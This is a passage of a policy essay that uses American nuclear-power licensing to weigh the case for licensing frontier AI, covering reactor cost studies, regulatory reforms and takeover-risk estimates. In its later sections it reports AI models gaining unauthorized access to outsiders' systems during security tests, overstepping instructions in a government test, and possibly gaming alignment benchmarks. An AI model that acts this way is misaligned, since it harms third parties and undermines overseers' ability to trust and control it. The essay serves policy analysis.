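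*Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) puts the turning point even earlier. Lang fitted learning curves to reactor construction costs in seven countries, before and after costs turned upward in each. American costs fell by 23 percent with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity until about 1967, then rose by 94 percent with each doubling. Lang calculates that if the early trend had lasted until 2015, an American reactor would have cost about 9 percent of what it did.

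The date weakens the case for blaming the NRC, which opened eight years later, or the accident, which came twelve years later. Regulation could still be a cause, because the Atomic Energy Commission was already licensing reactors. Lang doesn't investigate the causes, but he thinks a likely root cause is public fear about safety, which protesters encouraged from the mid-1960s, along with the political and regulatory response to that fear.

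His data may also overstate how much costs fell before 1967. Many of the first reactors were small demonstration plants, and manufacturers sold several of the next group at a fixed price for the finished plant. The recorded cost of those fixed-price plants is what the utility paid, which may be less than the manufacturer spent. If so, part of the later rise in recorded costs came from buyers starting to pay the full cost.

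Cheap natural gas came much later and did more to end the second attempt to expand nuclear power than the first. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 new reactors, but construction started on only four. Longstreth and colleagues blame the recession, which held down demand, and shale gas, which made gas-fired plants cheaper and less risky. They also mention new security rules after the attacks of September 2001, so regulation still played some part.

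### Where the money went

The Energy Information Administration studied plants begun between 1966 and 1977. Their cost per kilowatt, in 1982 dollars, rose from about $700 for the earliest to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. Three quarters of the increase came from using more land, labour, materials and equipment. This could mean that regulators demanded sturdier plants or that builders wasted more. The agency couldn't easily separate the two, because there is no direct measure of how much regulation a plant faces. It also found that utilities that managed their own construction had lower costs and got better with experience.

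Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to separate the causes of rising construction costs. They divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 parts and followed each from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. Some of the extra engineers were dealing with new safety rules and others with bad planning, so the 72 percent isn't the share due to regulation, though people sometimes treat it that way.

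The researchers modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, and found that its cost more than doubled from 1976 to 2017. They attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and procedures interfering with work on the site, and another 30 percent to research and development, mainly a redesign that needed much thicker steel. Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for other reasons, such as poor morale and missing tools. In one survey from the period, labourers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours.

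The 30 percent figure is the best available estimate of what safety rules cost directly, but it's easy to misuse. It covers one building that accounted for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and the researchers used their own judgement to assign causes to each change. It also leaves out indirect effects, though the redesign was partly for safety and constant rule changes can ruin morale. The true share for that building is probably above 30 percent, and nobody knows the share for a whole plant.

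### Did other countries avoid it?

If reactors inevitably get more expensive, American regulators deserve little of the blame. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus tested whether costs inevitably rise, using data on 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those ever built. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. They concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend".

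Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected almost all of this. They argued that leaving out interest hides much of the harm from delays. They said the French figures omitted €10 billion of construction costs, or €33 billion with interest, and that the South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility without an independent audit. They also pointed out that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs fell in the modern era. They complained that nobody could check the data, though readers can now download it from the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

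Koomey and his co-authors are right that rising costs were normal. But their objections don't explain why costs rose so much faster in the United States, and they agree that the rules after Three Mile Island added to the increase. South Korea's figures, if sound, are a problem for both sides. They suggest that reactors can get cheaper, but South Korean builders needed licences too, and a single state-owned utility built the same design repeatedly, which is not a free-market policy.

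The evidence supports a weaker first premise than Thierer needs. Regulation, especially rules that changed during construction, made American reactors considerably more expensive. But it was one of several causes of the halt, and slow growth in demand alone would have ended many of the projects.

### Lives lost and saved

The second premise is that the United States lost more from the missing plants than it gained in safety. The Japanese study that Thierer cites found 1,280 deaths from cold after electricity prices rose, which shows that giving up nuclear power can kill people. That figure includes only the effect of prices, so deaths from the smoke of the replacement fuels would be additional.

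The large estimates of the cost count deaths from air pollution. Lang cites an estimate by Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. He estimates that the plants nobody built would have prevented between 4.2 million and 9.5 million deaths by 2015. The higher figure assumes that construction would have kept accelerating for forty years as it did from 1960 to 1976, which is hard to believe given what happened to demand.

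These totals depend heavily on which fuel a reactor replaces. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. Lang assumes 60 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 4 for gas, so the reactor would save about 480 lives a year if it replaced coal and about 32 if it replaced gas. The coal figure is probably too high for American plants with modern filters. Even so, a reactor that replaced coal for forty years would have saved many lives, and the United States burned a lot of coal in those years.

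The rules also prevented accidents and cancers, though nobody can count how many. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, defend both LNT and ALARA. Critics of LNT say that the evidence of harm below 100 millisieverts (10 rem) is weak and that cells can repair small amounts of damage. Guerra and Khlaaf answer that some studies find more risk at low doses than LNT predicts, that the rival models lack good human data, and that the United Nations committee on radiation has repeatedly endorsed LNT as the practical choice. They add that ALARA already takes cost into account. They also note that minor faults at Three Mile Island grew into a meltdown because poorly trained operators turned off a vital safety system, the kind of failure that the later rules on training addressed.

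This is a good defence of LNT as a working assumption, but it doesn't show that the rules were worth their cost. Showing that would require an estimate of how many serious accidents the rules prevented. The second premise is plausible, mainly because coal was so deadly. It would be less plausible if looser rules had led to even one accident on the scale of Chernobyl.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

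The government is now trying something close to what the critics asked for. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, to reconsider LNT and ALARA, and to decide within 18 months on any application to build and run a new reactor. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the deadline applies even to designs with no safety record.

By July 2026 the NRC had more than 25 sets of rule changes under way. In March it finished a new licensing route for advanced reactors, which Congress had asked for in a law that took effect in 2019. On 1 July it proposed what it called the most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades.

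The NRC also issued a construction permit in 2026 to TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded, for a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming. TerraPower had applied in March 2024, more than a year before Trump's order, so the order could have affected only the later part of the review. The company used the old two-step route, so it still needs an operating licence.

Faster permits would show that the NRC had been slower than necessary, but not that its slowness stopped the industry, because companies can get permission and still not build, as at V.C. Summer. A building boom wouldn't prove that either, because electricity demand is growing quickly again, partly because of data centres, and both parties in Congress now support nuclear power. If orders rise, the cause could be demand, which was also part of the reason they fell.

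An Energy Department pilot programme comes closer to an experiment, since its reactors don't need an NRC licence. But a company that wants to sell the same design commercially will still have to satisfy the NRC. The most useful evidence would be the cost of several copies of one design built under the new rules, with a record of how much rework the regulator required. Even if builders take half as long as they did at Vogtle, the first such figures won't be available until the 2030s.

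## Does the nuclear lesson carry over to AI?

Even if licensing did most of the damage to American nuclear power, Thierer would still have to show that an AI licence would put a similar burden of proof on developers, and that AI is similar enough to nuclear power for that burden to do similar damage.

### What a delay would cost

A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, while AI developers replace their models within months, so the same delay uses up much more of a model's useful life. A one-year delay would add about 7 percent to the length of a construction project as long as Vogtle's, but it could make a model obsolete before anyone used it.

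The damage also depends on what developers need permission to do. Suppose a company trains a new model every six months and a regulator takes three months to review each one. If the company needs approval only for release, it can train the next model during the review. Every release comes three months late, but the company still trains six models in three years. If it needs approval before each training run, the cycle grows to nine months and it trains only four. Requiring a licence to train would therefore slow learning much more than requiring one to release, although late releases also delay what developers learn from users.

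Waiting for a license is in one respect cheaper for an AI developer than for a nuclear utility. A utility that has finished a reactor but can't run it pays interest on billions of dollars in construction costs while the plant earns nothing. An AI developer waiting to release a new model can still use its chips to serve customers with an older one.

Software is also easier to change than a reactor. When the NRC revised its rules, crews sometimes had to tear out finished work, but an AI developer can often retrain a model or add a filter and give every user the new version at once. The same speed makes rules go out of date, as Thierer complains. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in 2024, which would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million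 on the final training run of the model behind R1, not counting earlier experiments and the price of the chips. Winter and Bullock would let an agency define which models count, because it can update a definition faster than a legislature, though it could lower a threshold just as quickly.

An AI regulator would at least have few companies to watch. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have applied to about five. The Atomic Energy Commission fell behind partly because its caseload grew much faster than its staff. An agency overseeing so few developers could avoid falling behind if it could hire people who understood the models.

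### What a licence would test

Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by working out which combinations of failures would cause one. If a pump and its backup each fail once in a thousand tries, both should fail together once in a million. The estimate can be badly wrong if one event disables both, as the tsunami at Fukushima disabled most of the backup generators. Still, the method gives regulators a number to check against a benchmark. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is no more than one chance in 10,000 each year.

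Nobody can do this for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results from alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it's hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests.

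This is the best argument for the third premise. If the law demands proof of safety and nobody knows how to supply it, a licensing requirement amounts to a ban. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, met a version of this problem in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR 2026). METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. For instance, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. An official who had only the report, and who had to presume the model unsafe, should have refused to license a model that METR considered very low-risk. Anthropic would presumably have written a better report if its licence had depended on it.

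Congress could instead require developers to pass a fixed set of tests. That burden would be much lighter than a reactor builder's, so the third premise would be false. But if models can learn to game the tests, passing them wouldn't prove much. For now, a licence that offered real assurance about loss of control would be nearly impossible to get. People will see this as a reason either not to license AI or to stop building it, depending on how large they think the danger is.

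### Failures that spread

A reactor accident can ruin the land around the plant for decades, but it doesn't make other reactors melt down. A fault in an AI model is present in every copy. Most such faults are minor, and a company that runs the model on its own computers can fix or withdraw it. If the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

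Trial and error therefore suits only some AI failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. A sensible licensing scheme might make the same distinction and leave ordinary chatbot errors to the courts.

In both industries, some of the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems during security tests. Since 1957, federal law has required the owners of large reactors to arrange compensation for accidents in advance and has capped their liability. The United States has no comparable scheme for AI.

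### Thierer's test in late 2026

The irreversible failure that worries AI researchers most is a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a similarly grim message from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Days after the Toronto talk, Christiano said in an interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

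A takeover would clearly meet two of Thierer's five conditions for precaution, because it would be catastrophic and irreversible. It would also be tangible, since Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, and something that could happen within a year is fairly immediate. The remaining condition is that the harm be "highly probable". A 50 percent chance might count, but 10 percent doesn't in ordinary English, so Christiano's one-year estimate fails the test if a harm has to meet every condition. It passes easily if the harm's extreme severity and irreversibility can make up for its middling probability.

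Ten percent is also very high by the standards of nuclear licensing. Divided among five developers, it is 2 percent each, or 200 times the NRC's benchmark for one reactor. Even if Christiano's estimate were a hundred times too high, each developer's share would still be twice the benchmark. A takeover would also be far worse than a damaged core. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that the reactor figure draws on records of how pumps and valves fail, while Christiano's is a judgement about something that has never happened.

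METR's work is the best outside check on that judgement, though it covers models that already exist. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that in July its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning aims their developer didn't intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light, and Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

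So Thierer can say that the models of July 2026 didn't meet his test, but it would be risky to say the same of their successors, because limited ability stops being a safeguard as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

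Thierer has long argued that laws written for hypothetical worst cases prevent the best cases from happening. No AI has taken over anything, and experts have been wrong about new technologies before. But a harm that can happen only once stays hypothetical until it's too late to regulate it. Some smaller failures have already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a British government test, a model went beyond its instructions in ways that affected real people and organizations. These failures were much less serious than a takeover, but they are evidence that models can overstep both when people have told them not to and when no one thought to tell them.

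Winter and Bullock seem right that the free-market position usually depends, at least tacitly, on doubts about how capable AI will become. Opponents of licensing can reasonably set Christiano's warning aside if they expect progress to level off, but they need another reason for their position if they expect models to beat people at nearly everything within a few years.

Winter and Bullock argue that restrictions in democracies may not reduce the long-run risk, because authoritarian states would continue the research and because powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. This argument is stronger than calling the danger hypothetical, since it could hold even if Christiano's estimate is correct. But Christiano told Patel that developers should pause further algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets, since China could otherwise steal a superintelligent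 system while they were still building it. In that case, going faster wouldn't keep the United States ahead.

### Accidents and public trust

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. In a 2023 interview for a World Economic Forum podcast, he said that the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, "decimated the entire global nuclear industry". He argued that the way to destroy an industry is to "let it continue unregulated until it has a massive disaster". In his view, strict safety rules protect an industry by preventing the accident that would turn the public against it. Russell said that as a child he had hoped nuclear power would replace coal. He later said at an NDTV summit in New Delhi that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would make world leaders act on AI safety.

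Russell's evidence is that the number of new plants opening each year fell by a factor of about ten after Chernobyl. The fall was nearly that large, from more than 30 in 1985 to about five in a typical year of the 1990s. But plants take so long to build that utilities had decided before the 1986 accident not to order most of the ones missing from the early 1990s. American utilities had placed their last order in 1978, so Chernobyl can't have caused the American halt. It did help end nuclear power in Italy, where voters turned against it in a 1987 referendum.

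Chernobyl is also a strange example of an unregulated industry, because the Soviet state designed, owned and ran the plant. Russell himself says that nuclear power had regulation "from the beginning", and he blames the meltdown on corners cut in the design. No American licence could have prevented it. Similarly, licensing American AI developers wouldn't prevent an accident at a foreign one, and American developers might share the backlash.

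Three Mile Island fits his account better in its timing but worse in its details. Safety rules had limited the harm, the containment building worked, and nobody died, but the accident still frightened people and damaged the industry.

A free-market analyst can reply that the mistake was the overreaction. The extra deaths in Japan after it shut down its reactors are good evidence that a reaction can do more harm than an accident's radiation. But the analyst then concedes much of Russell's point, since on this account the accident caused the bad rules. If the public predictably overreacts, preventing an accident is worth more than the direct damage avoided. Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of damage and cost the industry another $99 billion in cancelled projects. A precaution that lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $10 million if only the damage counts,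 and $1 billion if the backlash counts too. No single company would spend that much, because its competitors would bear most of the $99 billion loss.

To test Russell's account against Thierer's, researchers would need cases in which public trust and regulation changed at different times. If Russell is right that lost trust stops an industry, reactor orders should fall after an accident even where the rules stay the same. If Thierer is right that rules stop it, orders should fall where regulators tighten them, even if the public remains calm. In the United States, fear and regulation both increased after Three Mile Island, so the US record can't show which one was responsible. Comparing countries that responded differently to the same foreign accident would be a better test, if the comparison accounted for electricity demand. For AI, researchers could track whether customers leave a developer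 after a serious incident but before any new law passes.

### A club of utilities

American utilities saw that one company's accident could hurt them all, and in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO sends teams that include staff from other utilities to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades the plant and gives the owner the results privately. A bad grade can raise the plant's insurance costs, and it embarrasses the chief executive in front of other chief executives.

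This looks a lot like the soft law that Thierer favours, but INPO also had a strong regulator behind it. INPO privately criticized the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Top executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO pressed the owner's board for changes.

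AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Most utilities of that era had local monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. AI companies compete for the same customers. METR saw extensive internal data when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. Competitors might accept inspections by a body that kept such information secret, but they would be unlikely to let each other's engineers carry them out.

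### The 1954 Act as a model

In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national-security think tank, praise the system that Thierer's side blames. Congress had reserved nuclear technology for the government in 1946, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies develop it under a single federal regulator. De La Bruyère and Picarsic credit this framework with helping the United States to innovate and lead safely for generations, and they want similarly clear federal rules for AI.

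The 1954 act is fairly called a liberalizing law because it opened the industry to private companies, though it also required them to get licences. De La Bruyère and Picarsic compare it with a government monopoly, while Thierer compares nuclear licensing with a market that requires no prior approval. AI developers already have the freedom the act gave utilities, so copying it now would restrict them. The idea of a single federal rulebook is easier to borrow. Chilson and Thierer also want a federal statute for frontier models, and one set of rules would spare developers from having to satisfy fifty states.

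### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock accept much of the free-market history. They think overregulation of nuclear power arguably deprived the country of cheap, clean energy, and that air pollution from other fuels probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. But they point out that hardly anyone would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market. They argue that if AI becomes as militarily important as nuclear fission, some regulation is inevitable, and a government that hasn't prepared will regulate badly.

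Their policy, "radical optionality", is to avoid heavy rules for now while the government builds up the staff, information and legal powers to act later. They would spend almost without limit on this, because they think even a 5 percent chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better would justify the money. But almost any programme could claim a 5 percent chance of helping, so the same argument would justify almost any spending. Their argument for preparation has held up better. They published the essay in April 2026, and in June the Commerce Department imposed its abrupt licence requirement on Anthropic. With agreed tests and clear legal powers, the department might have handled the suspected flaw without making Anthropic switch off two models for everyone.

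A free-market analyst might worry that a regulatory agency will look for things to regulate. Winter and Bullock admit that rules are hard to undo. One of their answers is the if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only when a specified event occurs, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of ability. This avoids restricting weak models out of fear of strong ones. But someone still has to measure the ability reliably, which has been a recurring problem for METR.

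### Rules without prior approval

Many of the measures Winter and Bullock want wouldn't make a developer wait for permission. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, much as several already did voluntarily. Under a reporting rule, developers send more sensitive information to the government privately, so competitors don't see it. Winter and Bullock describe the burden of the reporting rule proposed under Biden as roughly one email from each company every few months. They would add independent audits to check whether companies follow their own plans, and legal protection for employees who warn the government about serious dangers. SB 53 already protects employees, but only those whose work involves catastrophic risk.

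Thierer prefers liability to licences, and it also doesn't require developers to get permission first. Courts can use it to deal with fraud or a damaged computer network, but not a takeover, after which there might be no functioning court and nobody left to pay damages. The law could require developers to insure against lesser damage that they still couldn't afford.

Thierer's learning-curve argument doesn't apply to these rules as it does to a licence, because developers can keep building. But rules that don't require permission can still be costly. If Congress required developers to test their models and then revised the tests every few months, they could face the same kind of rework as the builders of nuclear plants. A duty to have a safety plan audited can also become a licence in effect, if a company may not release a model until the auditor approves the plan.
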